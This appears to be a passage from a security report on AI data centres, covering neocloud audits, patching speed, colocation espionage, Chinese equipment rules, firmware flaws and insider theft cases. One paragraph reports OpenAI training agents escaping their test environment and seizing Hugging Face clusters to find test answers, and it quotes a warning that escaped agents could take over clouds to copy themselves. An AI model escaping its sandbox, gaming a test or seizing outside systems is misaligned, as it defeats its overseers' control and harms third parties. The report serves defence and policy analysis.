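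The audit describes the spring and summer of 2026, and the repairs have presumably removed these faults. But a company that updated its software because an outsider wrote to it several times has not shown that it will notice the next flaw by itself. Nanos and colleagues know of only one neocloud, Together, that pays outside researchers for reporting faults. Most of the others offer at best a contact address.

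Large, established clouds can have such lapses too. SemiAnalysis found an Nvidia driver older than the minimum safe version in one of the environments it tested on Microsoft's Azure, although Azure passed other checks that a poorly rated provider failed.

The strongest reason not to apply these findings to the most valuable models is that their owners rent differently. According to Nanos and colleagues, leading AI companies rent whole machines without the provider's software, assume when designing their systems that no part of the network is trustworthy, and generally let the provider's staff view the systems but not change them. Some providers also separate customers by default. CoreWeave's *Products & Services* says that each machine in its Kubernetes service has only one tenant, though this is the company's own description.

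Renting whole machines removes the risk of another customer escaping from a container or virtual machine on the same server, but the networks, storage and monitoring outside the server are still shared. It also makes the network card more important, because each customer has full control of a machine that will later go to someone else. A leading AI company can demand a freshly installed card and a separate network, and has engineers who can check that it got them. A start-up with a promising model and 32 GPUs may lack the influence to demand these and the staff to check them.

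The faults are elementary on RAND's scale. Exploiting a three-year-old public flaw or using an ordinary diagnostic tool takes at most a professional making a modest effort, the kind of attacker that SL2 should stop. Any weights a customer kept on the cluster with the outdated control system were probably not safe even from that attacker, let alone from a foreign intelligence service.

### Patching speed and attackers' speed

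Only a handful of the neoclouds in the audit had an automated way to follow security notices and update their systems. Most of the others installed updates on a fixed schedule, once a month or less often. If fixes come out at random times, a monthly schedule leaves a known flaw open for about two weeks on average and sometimes for a month. That risk was tolerable when attackers needed weeks to turn a published description of a flaw into a working attack. AI models can now do much of this work, and attackers can study the fix itself to locate the flaw.

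The clearest evidence that attackers are using AI on a large scale comes from government agencies. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the agency attributed the rise to attack software that combines automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to closed ones. These tools cost little to run, and they work faster and search more thoroughly than people. In minutes, they can find a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

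US agencies have described the same pattern. *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), a bulletin from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, reported "numerous" incidents across federal bodies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure by November. The FBI followed on 5 December with a notice, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). "Super Intelligence" here means AI. Skinner (2026) explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that an executive order requires the term.

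In its notice, the FBI warns that AI-enabled attacks rapidly combine several minor misconfigurations to gain administrative control. It advises organisations to fix the weaknesses that could lead an attacker to something important, whatever their individual severity ratings. The audit found this problem at the provider with the outdated control system. Any one of its faults might have waited for the next maintenance period, but together they exposed the whole cluster. The FBI also wants organisations to revoke stolen credentials and isolate affected machines automatically, because people react too slowly.

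An incident in July 2026 shows how fast such an attack can happen. AI agents that OpenAI was training broke out of their test environment and, from 9 July, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to find the answers to a test. According to Nanos and colleagues, the agents had administrator control of several of Hugging Face's Kubernetes clusters by 11 July, helped by the absence of a rule that would have rejected programs with excessive privileges. Hugging Face detected and contained them on 13 July, so the whole episode would have fitted between two monthly updates. A few days after the audit came out, the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever warned that the next agents to escape would try to take over a neocloud to run more copies of themselves. Nanos and colleagues quote his warning in the full ratings report.

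Some AI-assisted attackers are less capable. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) describes a ransomware attack in which an agent rewrote its attack code in 31 seconds. The attacker may have given the victim an invented payment address and failed to encrypt the data recoverably. According to Martin, the NCSC's November post says that current tools are noisy and therefore easy to detect, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

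SemiAnalysis also checked whether the number of published software flaws had jumped, as it should have if AI has transformed the search for them. It found no clear change in quarterly counts for five products that GPU clusters depend on: Nvidia's GPU driver, its CUDA software, PyTorch, Kubernetes and Docker. The count rose for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that nearly all these servers use, but the rise was not statistically significant.

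However, published flaws did increase at organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding flaws with AI, compared with similar organisations outside it. They also rose in Nvidia's and AMD's AI software as a whole, but that could be because people were using and changing the software much more. Nanos and colleagues warn that they ran many comparisons, so a few positive results might be due to chance.

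At the start of November, the head of the NCSC said that the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in the previous month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Officials had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. On 1 December, after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute, the NCSC told organisations to apply updates within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Few of the neoclouds in the audit could have applied updates that quickly in the summer.

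The flat counts are consistent with the rise in attacks. SemiAnalysis counted newly published software flaws, whereas the agencies counted incidents, and both the NCSC and CISA say that attackers mostly use familiar weaknesses. A monitoring key with excessive permissions or a wrongly set partition never appears in a list of software flaws, because the software is working as designed. Attacks on such mistakes could double while the published counts stayed level. Providers with a backlog of old mistakes have less and less time to fix them before somebody finds them.

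None of these agencies says that AI-assisted attackers have singled out neoclouds. The case for faster patching at neoclouds is based on a general rise in attacks and on the weaknesses the audit found, and no known breach connects the two.

### Sharing a building

In colocation, several companies keep their own computers and other equipment in one data centre, and a landlord supplies the power, cooling and network connections. Shah and Feldman (2026) argue in a September Lawfare article, *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, that colocation gives Chinese intelligence an easy route to American AI companies. Shah is a former national security official at the US Department of Commerce, and Feldman has worked as an AI engineer for several federal agencies.

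Shah and Feldman note that American and Chinese companies rent space in the same buildings, sometimes a rack apart, and that Chinese companies must obey their country's intelligence laws. Tenants have legitimate reasons to enter the building often, as do the local contractors who replace parts, many of them on short assignments. Someone with regular access could plant a listening device near a neighbour's rack or replace a component with an altered one. Doors, cameras and access logs are supposed to prevent this, but Shah and Feldman think that a patient insider could get around them and that the risk is greater abroad, where US rules do not apply.

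In their view, the building boom makes the problem worse. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent are investing billions of dollars in data centres in South-East Asia, where American companies are also looking for space. Vacancy rates have been close to zero for three years, so tenants accept what they can get, and landlords rarely disclose who else is in the building. Speed has a different effect here than in the rushed cluster. Even if the landlord has installed every lock and camera on time, the tenant has no realistic chance to choose its neighbours.

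Shah and Feldman say that colocation makes up more than 90 per cent of the world's public data centres and about a fifth of global computing capacity. The share of capacity is the better guide to what is at risk, because the share of data centres counts small and huge buildings equally. A company training a leading model on tens of thousands of linked chips will probably fill a hall or a whole site, so it is less likely to have a Chinese tenant in the next rack. That risk applies more to smaller deployments, such as servers that run a finished model close to its users. Those servers also hold the model's weights, so the danger remains, but it probably affects fewer of the largest training runs than the article implies.

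A tenant can also protect itself by renting a locked cage or a separate room, sealing its racks, supervising contractors and checking replacement parts before installing them. Shah and Feldman want regulators to set minimum standards of this kind for access, staff screening and hardware in buildings that house sensitive AI projects. They say AI companies should at least find out who their neighbours are. Two US proposals, both now effectively abandoned, would have partly addressed these concerns. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making cloud providers verify the identity of customers who train AI models, and a January 2025 rule would have required separate servers for some model weights.

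The article gives no example of one colocation tenant tampering with another's equipment. Its only actual case is a Chinese-owned data facility near a nuclear missile base in Wyoming, which US officials closed in 2024 because they feared surveillance. That case was about the facility's owner and location, and the article does not say that officials found any spying. The rest describes what someone with access could do. As with stolen weights, the lack of a known case proves little, but without one there is no basis for estimating how often tampering occurs, or whether it is a greater danger than the ordinary configuration errors that SemiAnalysis found using a customer's login.

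## Foreign equipment, firmware and a shelved US rule

A company that shares its building with no Chinese tenants can still install equipment that somebody altered before delivery. In 2025 the US Commerce Department drafted a rule to restrict sales of Chinese equipment for American data centres. The Trump administration shelved it in early 2026, and restrictions introduced since then cover only part of what the rule would have covered.

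### The Commerce Department's draft

The department never published the draft, so outsiders know only its outline. In a June 2025 budget request, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security promised rules to restrict Chinese access to US cars, telecoms networks, drones and data centres (BIS, 2025). The department's regulatory agenda for that spring included a rule called "Networking Equipment and Services in Data Centers". Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) lists it as a new item at the final stage of rule-making. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds New Foreign-Made Consumer Routers, Signaling the Administration's Shifting ICTS Approach* (2026) describes it as an interim final rule, which can take effect before the agency has considered public comments. This was probably the rule the administration shelved.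 If so, it dealt mainly with switches, routers and related services, and would not have covered transformers or chillers.

The authority came from Executive Order 13873, which Trump signed in 2019. The Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* describes a power to block or set conditions on the purchase, import, installation or use of information and communications technology from companies under a foreign adversary's control. The power applies only if the technology poses an undue or unacceptable risk. Because it covers use, Commerce could in principle restrict equipment that is already running.

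The US seems to have shelved the rule for diplomatic reasons. The Standard's *US China trade detente fuels mothballing of key China tech curbs*, a Reuters story based largely on unnamed sources, links the decision to the trade truce of October 2025, in which China agreed to delay restrictions on exports of rare-earth minerals. Afterwards, managers told the Commerce office responsible for foreign technology threats to "focus on Iran and Russia". The rule was already moving slowly because the undersecretary in charge wanted support from the White House and the commerce secretary first.

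Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, objected that the US was letting China gain new leverage over data centres while trying to escape China's leverage over rare earths. Wendy Cutler, a former trade official, thought the pause was to be expected because China had shown it was willing to cut off the minerals, but she did not argue that the equipment was safe.

One of Reuters' sources said the office's new head might revive some of the measures if relations soured after Trump's visit to Beijing. The visit took place in May, and in September Shah and Feldman still described the data centre rule as shelved. The delay matters more when construction is fast, because a rule that covers only new sales would leave in place any equipment installed before it took effect. The property firm Jones Lang LaSalle expects US data centre capacity to grow by nearly 120 per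 cent by 2030.

### What the FCC has restricted instead

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must authorise most electronic devices before anyone can sell them in the US. It keeps a Covered List of equipment that national security officials consider an unacceptable risk, and it cannot authorise anything on the list. Morgan Lewis concluded in April that the administration had begun using this list instead of Commerce's powers.

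The FCC's Covered List originally named companies such as Huawei and ZTE. It now also restricts whole categories of foreign-made technology (Badgi, *The FCC Covered List*, 2026). Four steps in 2026 are relevant to data centres. *FCC Introduces New Bans on Chinese-Produced Equipment Linked to Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the think tank FDD, covers the June step, and the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters* (2026) covers the July step. *China optical transceivers avoid US FCC curbs* (Lee and Cheng, 2026) and *중국산 광트랜시버, 美 규제서 제외…AI 데이터센터 업계 '안도'* (Kwon, 2026), a Korean news report, cover September.

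| Date in 2026 | FCC action | Relevance to data centres |
|---|---|---|
| 23 March | Listed foreign-made consumer routers | Slight, because routers for large organisations are outside the definition |
| 26 June | Moved to bar imports of all equipment from listed companies, including older models | Closes off remaining supplies from companies such as Huawei |
| 28 July | Listed foreign-made power inverters | Covers solar and battery plants that help to supply data centres |
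| September | Refused authorisation to devices with certain logic components from listed companies | Reaches inside some network equipment, but spares Chinese optical transceivers |

The list does not require anyone to remove equipment. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* explains that when the FCC lists a category, models it has already authorised can generally stay on sale, but new models cannot get approval. The effect therefore grows gradually as manufacturers replace their products.

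The category bans also cover foreign devices from countries other than China. A device counts as foreign if its maker assembles it abroad, or if domestic parts make up 65 per cent or less of the cost of its components, with an exception for some off-the-shelf products. Makers who want an exemption must submit a plan to manufacture in the US. In August the FCC published a decision to remove inverters that qualify for a US manufacturing tax credit from the bans. These conditions serve industrial policy as well as security, and devices made in the US can still have badly written firmware.

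### Two different risks

Someone may have tampered with a Chinese component, and China may refuse to supply a replacement when it fails. Inspection helps with tampering but not with supply. Stockpiling spares solves the supply problem, but the spares may also have been tampered with. The balance between the two risks varies widely by type of equipment.

Builders depend less on China for servers and accelerators than the number of Chinese parts might suggest. Taiwan's TSMC makes Nvidia's leading chips, and Taiwanese companies assemble many of the servers, often in Taiwan, Mexico or the US. Chinese factories supply many of the smaller parts, such as circuit boards and connectors. Tampering could do severe harm, because an altered management controller could give an intruder control of a server that holds model weights.

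In the best-known allegation, which remains unproven, Bloomberg Businessweek reported in 2018 that Chinese agents had hidden tiny chips on circuit boards made for the server company Supermicro. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied it, and nobody has publicly shown an altered board.

**Network equipment.** American companies such as Nvidia, Arista and Cisco sell many of the switches in US AI data centres, but the optical transceivers plugged into them often come from China. Transceivers turn electrical signals into light and back, and a large cluster needs huge numbers of them. Kwon cites an estimate by the research firm Counterpoint that Chinese companies accounted for about two thirds of global shipments in 2025 and about 60 per cent of revenue from transceivers for data communications. *FCC proposes import ban on Chinese optical transceivers* (Martindale, 2026) puts China's share of the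 world market at 56 per cent. These figures probably measure slightly different things, but all imply heavy dependence on Chinese suppliers.

An altered transceiver could fail at a chosen moment and interrupt a training run. Stealing data with one would be harder, since it has little memory and would need some way to send the data out. A ban would hurt China too. Kwon adds that Chinese makers still rely on foreign suppliers for some advanced components, so either side could put pressure on the other by withholding supplies.

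The clearest documented case of tampering with network equipment involves the US National Security Agency (NSA). An NSA document that journalists published in 2014 described staff intercepting shipments, installing surveillance implants and sending the equipment on to its buyers. The manufacturer's nationality offered no protection, because the tampering happened in transit.

For transformers, supply is a greater worry than corrupted software, because they are mostly copper and steel and have little software apart from their monitoring and control equipment. Replacing a large one is slow even when no government interferes. The National Infrastructure Advisory Council, which advises the US president, reported in 2024 that buyers were waiting 80 to 210 weeks. China could make the shortage worse, but it does not control supply alone, because Mexico and South Korea are also major suppliers.

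US officials suspected one Chinese transformer and in 2019 diverted it from the port of Houston to Sandia National Laboratories for examination. The government has not published the results.

Caterpillar, Cummins and Rolls-Royce are among the leading makers of large diesel generators. None of them is Chinese, but they buy parts internationally. A generator's electronic controls are a plausible target for attackers. In a 2007 test at Idaho National Laboratory, government researchers destroyed a 2.25-megawatt diesel generator using only computer commands.

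Inverters turn direct current from solar panels and batteries into the alternating current the grid uses, and many have a remote connection. The FCC's notice warns that foreign companies could switch them off or use them to collect data. Axios' *Trump administration bans Chinese hardware with eye on AI race* (2026) describes inverters as key infrastructure for powering AI data centres. The ban covers models designed to run in parallel with the grid, so it probably leaves out most of the battery units that keep a data centre running through a short power cut.

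Reuters reported in May 2025 that US experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese inverters. It also reported that someone in China had disabled inverters in the US and elsewhere in November 2024, which led to a dispute between two suppliers. The incident shows that remote shutdown is possible, but it is not evidence of a state operation.

**Cooling.** American, Japanese, European and Chinese companies all make large chillers, and no reliable public figure exists for China's share of the equipment in US data centres. Tampering would most likely involve the controllers that run pumps, valves and fans. A wrong command can disrupt cooling, as happened by accident in Singapore in October 2023. During an upgrade at an Equinix data centre, a contractor mistakenly sent a signal that closed valves in the chilled-water system. The building overheated, and the banks DBS and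 Citibank lost services. A government minister told parliament that about 2.5 million payments and cash-machine transactions had failed.

### Why firmware is hard to check

Firmware survives a reinstallation of the operating system because it is stored in separate memory chips on the circuit boards, which the installer does not overwrite. A modern server has many such chips, in the management controller, network cards, drives and power supplies, and several companies may have written the code in them. Buyers usually receive this code in a form that only a machine can easily read.

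The usual way to check which firmware a device is running is to query the device itself, but a compromised device can return a false answer. In 2021 the Iranian security company Amnpardaz described malware called iLOBleed, which infected the management controllers of HPE servers and repeatedly wiped the servers' disks. When an administrator tried to install new firmware, the malware blocked the update but reported it as successful.

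Digital signatures help because they let a device reject code that its manufacturer did not sign. They confirm where the code came from, but not that it is free of flaws. A stronger defence uses a separate security chip to measure the firmware before the server starts and compare the result with an approved value. This works only if the chip is sound and the buyer has an approved value it can trust.

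The pace of construction makes manual inspection impractical. The first cluster at Colossus 2 had about 110,000 accelerators, or 27,500 servers at four accelerators each. If an engineer needed an hour to open each server and read its chips directly, the work would take about 14 working years. xAI built the whole cluster in under eight months. Inspecting a random sample of 300 servers would be feasible, but if one server in a thousand had altered firmware, the sample would have only about a 26 per cent chance of including one. If an attacker altered only a single carefully chosen server, the sample would almost certainly miss it.

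### One supplier's flaw in many brands

Server makers often buy their management-controller firmware from a specialist. More than a dozen have used MegaRAC, from the US company AMI, so a single flaw in it can appear in servers from several manufacturers. In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed such a flaw, CVE-2024-54085.

The flaw let an attacker who could reach the controller over a network bypass its login check, then take over the server, install malicious firmware or make the machine unusable. It received 10 out of 10 on the standard severity scale. Eclypsium confirmed the flaw in equipment from HPE, Asus and ASRock Rack, including an HPE model designed for AI training.

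AMI released a fix to server makers on 11 March 2025. Each manufacturer had to adapt it to its own products before customers could install it, usually with some downtime. Asus published updates for four affected motherboards in April. On 25 June CISA added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. It was the first management-controller flaw on the list. CISA gave federal agencies until 16 July to act, about four months after AMI's fix. It did not identify the attackers or their victims.

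Updating the firmware closes the flaw, but attackers may have exploited it before the update. The number of servers that still lack the fix is unknown. Old servers may never receive it if their manufacturer has stopped supporting them.

The NSA and CISA had warned in June 2023 that many organisations neglected these controllers. They advised operators to put the controllers on an isolated network, change the default passwords and update the firmware regularly. An isolated network would have protected many operators from this flaw before the fix arrived, although an intruder already inside that network could still have exploited it.

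Excluding Chinese equipment would not have prevented the problem, because AMI is American. Nor would it have prevented some of the network attacks that officials cite in support of restrictions. According to Morrison Foerster, the government justified its router ban partly by pointing to Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group. When the US Justice Department disrupted a network of routers that the group had taken over, it said most were old Cisco and Netgear models that no longer received security updates. A rule about Chinese suppliers addresses deliberate tampering by those suppliers, but it does little about accidental flaws in other companies' firmware, which attackers have also used.

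### Gladstone AI's claim of cheap sabotage

The most alarming claim about data centre equipment comes from an April 2025 study by Edouard and Jeremie Harris of Gladstone AI. Perrigo's TIME article, *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, gives the fullest account of how they worked. The brothers spent a year on the research and spoke to national security officials, data centre operators and researchers at leading AI companies. They also visited a data centre run by a large US technology company, together with former special forces members who specialised in cyberespionage.

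They concluded that every leading AI data centre was vulnerable to Chinese theft and sabotage. They claimed that one possible attack would cost as little as $20,000 and could put a $2 billion data centre out of action for six months to a year. They also expected China to delay shipments of replacement parts, especially if it thought the US was close to building superintelligence.

If the claim is right, the damage would far exceed the cost of the attack. Suppose 65 per cent of the $2 billion went on servers and networking equipment with a useful life of six years, roughly in line with Alphabet's accounts. That equipment would lose about $217 million of its value each year, so an outage of six to twelve months would waste $108 million to $217 million. That is at least 5,000 times the cost of the attack, before counting lost revenue and repairs.

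Outsiders cannot check the $20,000 figure because the public version of the study omits the details of the attack. Omitting them is responsible if the attack would work, but it means outsiders cannot judge whether the target has a spare, whether operators could repair it sooner or whether the figure includes the cost of the attacker's preparation. The authors say the full version circulated in the White House, which did not respond to TIME's request for comment.

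They also heard about two real incidents. In one, an attacker stole intellectual property from a large technology company's AI data centre. In the other, an attack on a single component failed, but could have shut a similar site for months. The published accounts do not name the companies or the component. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an independent expert, told TIME that Chinese intelligence outmatched the defences of US AI companies. His example was that criminals had stolen data from Nvidia, so his comment supports the warning about espionage more than the claim about cheap sabotage.

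OpenAI said the study's claims about the company's security appeared outdated. Its reply was about a former researcher's account of weaknesses at the company, not the vulnerability of power or cooling equipment.

A 2013 attack makes the general idea plausible. Gunmen with ordinary rifles damaged 17 transformers at the Metcalf electricity substation in California, causing about $15 million of damage. The owner rerouted power to avoid a blackout and repaired the site in 27 days. A data centre with no alternative supply might wait much longer if its transformer were damaged beyond repair. The study's outage of six to twelve months is therefore credible for some failures, but no public evidence supports the claim that an attack costing $20,000 could reliably cause one.

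### From building controls to an outage

An intruder can sabotage a data centre by sending commands to unaltered components. Operators connect their power and cooling controls to networks so that staff can watch a large site from one room and suppliers can diagnose faults remotely. An intruder may enter through a supplier's remote connection, or through the office network if the operator has not separated it properly from the building controls. Many industrial controllers were designed for isolated networks and do not check who is sending a command.

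The first directly relevant official warning was about uninterruptible power supplies, the battery units that keep servers running until generators start. In March 2022 CISA and the US Department of Energy said attackers were gaining access to internet-connected units, often because owners had never changed the default passwords. They told organisations to take the units' management interfaces off the internet.

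In a February 2024 advisory, CISA, the NSA, the FBI and allied agencies reported that the hacking group Volt Typhoon had entered the office networks of US communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept access to some victims for at least five years. The agencies assessed that the group was preparing to disrupt physical systems in a future crisis, which could include manipulating the heating, ventilation and air conditioning in server rooms.

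In Ukraine, attackers went beyond preparation and remotely cut electricity to about 225,000 customers of three power companies in December 2015, according to a US government investigation. They also corrupted the firmware of communications devices at substations, which prevented staff from restoring remote control, and reportedly scheduled the backup power for some of the companies' servers to switch off. The attack involved building controls, firmware and backup power, all of which AI data centres also have.

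None of these advisories concerns an AI data centre, but the consequences could come faster in one. A rack that draws more than 100 kilowatts gives off about as much heat as 50 electric kettles, so staff have little time to react if the cooling liquid stops flowing. The chips should shut themselves down before they are damaged, so an attack on the cooling would most likely cause an outage, whereas an attack on the electrical systems could also destroy equipment that takes a year or more to replace.

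The main protections are to separate the building controls from other networks, allow remote access only when a supplier needs it, and fit simple safety cut-outs that no network command can override. Staff also need to practise running the equipment by hand. A rushed opening makes access harder to limit, because suppliers need broad access while they test their equipment, and somebody has to remember to revoke that access afterwards.

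### What it would cost to exclude Chinese parts

The main objection to a broad ban is that the US cannot build data centres quickly without Chinese equipment. *Trump's China crackdown could target AI data center gear* (Hendel and Desrochers, 2026) cites three industry officials who said the administration was considering import restrictions on network components, and reports that industry officials were anxious about how far these would go. *FCC optics ban would hit US hyperscalers, Counterpoint says* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the big US cloud companies might bear the cost of a ban on transceivers. The FCC's final rules did not include transceivers.

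CCIA (2026), a trade body for technology companies, estimates that the FCC's actions in 2026 could cost $5.3 billion over five years, or about $7.7 billion if the commission adopts everything it has proposed. The larger figure is about $1.5 billion a year. The four biggest spenders planned to invest at least $720 billion in 2026, so even if they paid the entire direct cost, it would be around 0.2 per cent of that. CCIA opposes the proposals, so it has no reason to underestimate their cost.

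Delays could cost much more. Epoch AI's estimates imply that a finished one-gigawatt data centre loses about $650 million a month if it cannot operate, even though it uses no electricity. If a missing part held up one such site for ten weeks, the loss would match CCIA's higher estimate for a whole year. The objection is therefore much stronger for parts with few other suppliers than for parts that simply cost more elsewhere.

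Electrical equipment is the most likely source of delay. RAND's *Supply Chain, Energy, and AI Nexus* (2026) says that more than half of North America faces a substantial risk of energy shortfalls within five to ten years, and that weak supply chains for critical electrical equipment can delay new capacity. These supply problems affect grid connections, on-site power plants and temporary off-grid supplies. A company that builds its own power station still needs much of the same equipment.

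RAND's findings support the objection to a sudden ban on Chinese transformers and switchgear, but not continued dependence on them, because a shortage also makes it more damaging if China withholds spare parts. For a transformer with simple controls, buying a spare from another country and checking the control unit may do more good than banning the whole machine. The case for excluding Chinese inverters, management controllers and other networked devices is stronger, because tampering could give an attacker remote control.

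Transceivers fall between these cases. They contain firmware, and Chinese companies make most of them. A gradual restriction on new purchases would give other manufacturers time to expand, but Chinese units would stay in use for several more years. Operators could meanwhile encrypt traffic before it reaches the transceivers, which would make an altered unit much less useful for theft. They could also keep spares from a second supplier to shorten the outage if such a unit failed.

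## Insiders and access to model weights

An employee with a badge and a login can get inside without altering any equipment. In January 2026 a US jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing documents about the company's AI computing systems. In October the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on a charge of secretly recording conversations. Neither case is known to involve model weights, but both suggest that a company's own staff can do a lot before anyone stops them.

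### The Google documents

Linwei Ding joined Google in May 2019 and worked on software that made GPUs more efficient. Tseng (2026), in *Ex-Google Engineer Convicted of Stealing AI Infrastructure Secrets for Chinese Ventures*, reports that the files Ding took described how Google designs, builds and operates its AI computing systems. The files covered Google's TPUs, its GPU systems and its SmartNIC network cards, according to Tech Newsday's *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for China-linked startups* (2026). They could save a rival years of work on making thousands of chips act as one machine. They might also help a saboteur choose a target, although prosecutors did not accuse Ding of sabotage.

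Accounts differ on how much Ding copied. Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets* reports, citing court records, that he copied more than 2,000 pages between May 2022 and April 2023. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* quotes a prosecutor who told the jury that Ding had transferred over 14,000 files by May 2023. The larger figure may include files that were not confidential. The prosecutor also said that Ding got around Google's monitoring by pasting text and diagrams into a notes program on a work laptop and exporting them from there.

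During the same period Ding became chief technology officer of a Chinese company called RongShu, then founded an AI supercomputing company with its chief executive. Google began to uncover the scheme in December 2023, shortly after Ding gave a public presentation at a Chinese technology conference. That was about 19 months after the copying began and at least seven months after most of it had ended. According to the 2024 indictment, Google found the earlier uploads by going back through its network records, which it did only after something else had made it suspicious. The indictment also alleged that a colleague had scanned Ding's badge at a Google building while Ding was in China, which made the door records wrong.

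On 29 January 2026 the jury found Ding guilty of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* says the trial lasted 11 days, and Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) says the jury took only three hours to reach its verdict. The maximum penalty is 15 years for each espionage count and 10 for each trade secret count. It is unclear whether the judge has since sentenced him. The headline of Suresh's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Sentenced For ‘Economic Espionage’* (2026) suggests so, but the article describes only the conviction.

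### The recorder at OpenAI

The engineer, a 35-year-old Saudi national, had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), staff found a recorder on 30 September plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. OpenAI concluded that it had been there for about two days. Executives used the room to discuss research, product plans and dealings with governments, and the engineer was not authorised to enter it.

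Forlini (2026), in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device*, reports that a specialist team found the recorder while sweeping the room for such devices. OpenAI said it then restricted the engineer's access to its systems and parts of the office, took back company equipment and agreed the date of dismissal with the FBI. Prosecutors say the engineer went back into the room on 5 October and looked behind the television. Forlini calls this "a continued breakdown in security", but does not say whether the restrictions were already in force that day. The engineer was arrested and dismissed on 9 October.

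The only charge is using, or trying to use, a device to intercept spoken conversations. It carries up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. The engineer pleaded not guilty on 6 November, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese news report based on one in the Wall Street Journal. A later 凤凰网 report, *OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获准100万美元保释，将戴电子脚镣居家候审* (2026), gives January 2027 as the trial date.

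OpenAI said on 13 October that it had "no indications" of the engineer "inappropriately accessing or exfiltrating model weights, source code, or customer data". The statement did not mention conversations, which were what the recorder could capture. It also predated some of the prosecutors' claims. By late November, they said they had found dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings or conversations, made throughout September, on the engineer's personal computer, according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Saudi National Charged In OpenAI Bugging To Be Released* (2026). If that is right, most of the recordings were made before the known recorder was in place. Prosecutors also allege uploads to Dropbox and photographs of confidential files, according to Moon (2026) in *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*.

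Nobody has shown that a government was behind the alleged theft. Prosecutors said the Saudi government had paid for one-way tickets home for the former OpenAI engineer's family. But on 24 November the judge allowed the engineer's release on a $1 million bond, and The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* quotes the judge as saying, "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now." The defence said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft or of work for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that their investigation was not finished.

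OpenAI found its recorder in two days, while Google took 19 months to discover the copying. This is probably mainly because OpenAI's team searched the room without waiting for a reason to suspect anyone. Such a search would not have caught Ding, though, and if the September recordings are genuine, OpenAI's search also missed something.

Both engineers sought material much smaller than a set of weights. Even at a megabyte per page, 2,000 pages would total two gigabytes, or 1/500 the size of a one-terabyte model. A limit on outbound data that would stop someone from copying the model might not slow the theft of the documents.

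### Office systems and weight storage

In October 2026 the security start-up Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in under 12 hours. The agents reached salary records and internal messages, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026). Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said the intrusion had not exposed model weights, source code or customers' conversations with its models. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report flaws. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

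The two accounts are compatible on the main point, because a company can have weak office software and still keep its weights on separate, much better protected machines. An attacker who reads the payroll has not reached the model, and calling such a breach a near-theft of weights is an exaggeration. But the description of this separation comes from Anthropic itself, and Cathedral's test did not measure how strong the separation is.

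Office systems matter to weight security because they contain information about the people who can reach the weights. Salary records and messages could help a foreign agency find out who has access, who is unhappy and who might need money. They could also help an intruder impersonate a colleague. An AI company therefore has good reason to protect its personnel files better than most businesses do.

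### What the public record shows about stolen weights

As of December 2025, the International AI Safety Report had found no confirmed theft of a leading developer's closed weights, and none appears to have become public since.

Models have also been stolen or leaked in less serious cases. In October 2022 hackers stole code and image models from NovelAI, a small company. In March 2023 Meta's LLaMA weights appeared online after Meta had shared them with approved researchers. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked a compressed copy of an older model. The Mistral leak, and apparently the Meta leak, began with someone who had legitimate access to the weights, so a company's insiders can include people it does not employ.

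Developers can often keep the theft of model weights secret. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires them to report stolen weights to the state only if the theft leads to death or injury, and it exempts the reports from public-records requests. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI has a broader reporting requirement, but signatories report to regulators rather than the public. OpenAI did not report its 2023 breach to the authorities, which shows that a developer may stay silent when it has the choice. Thefts can also go unreported because the developer has not noticed them.

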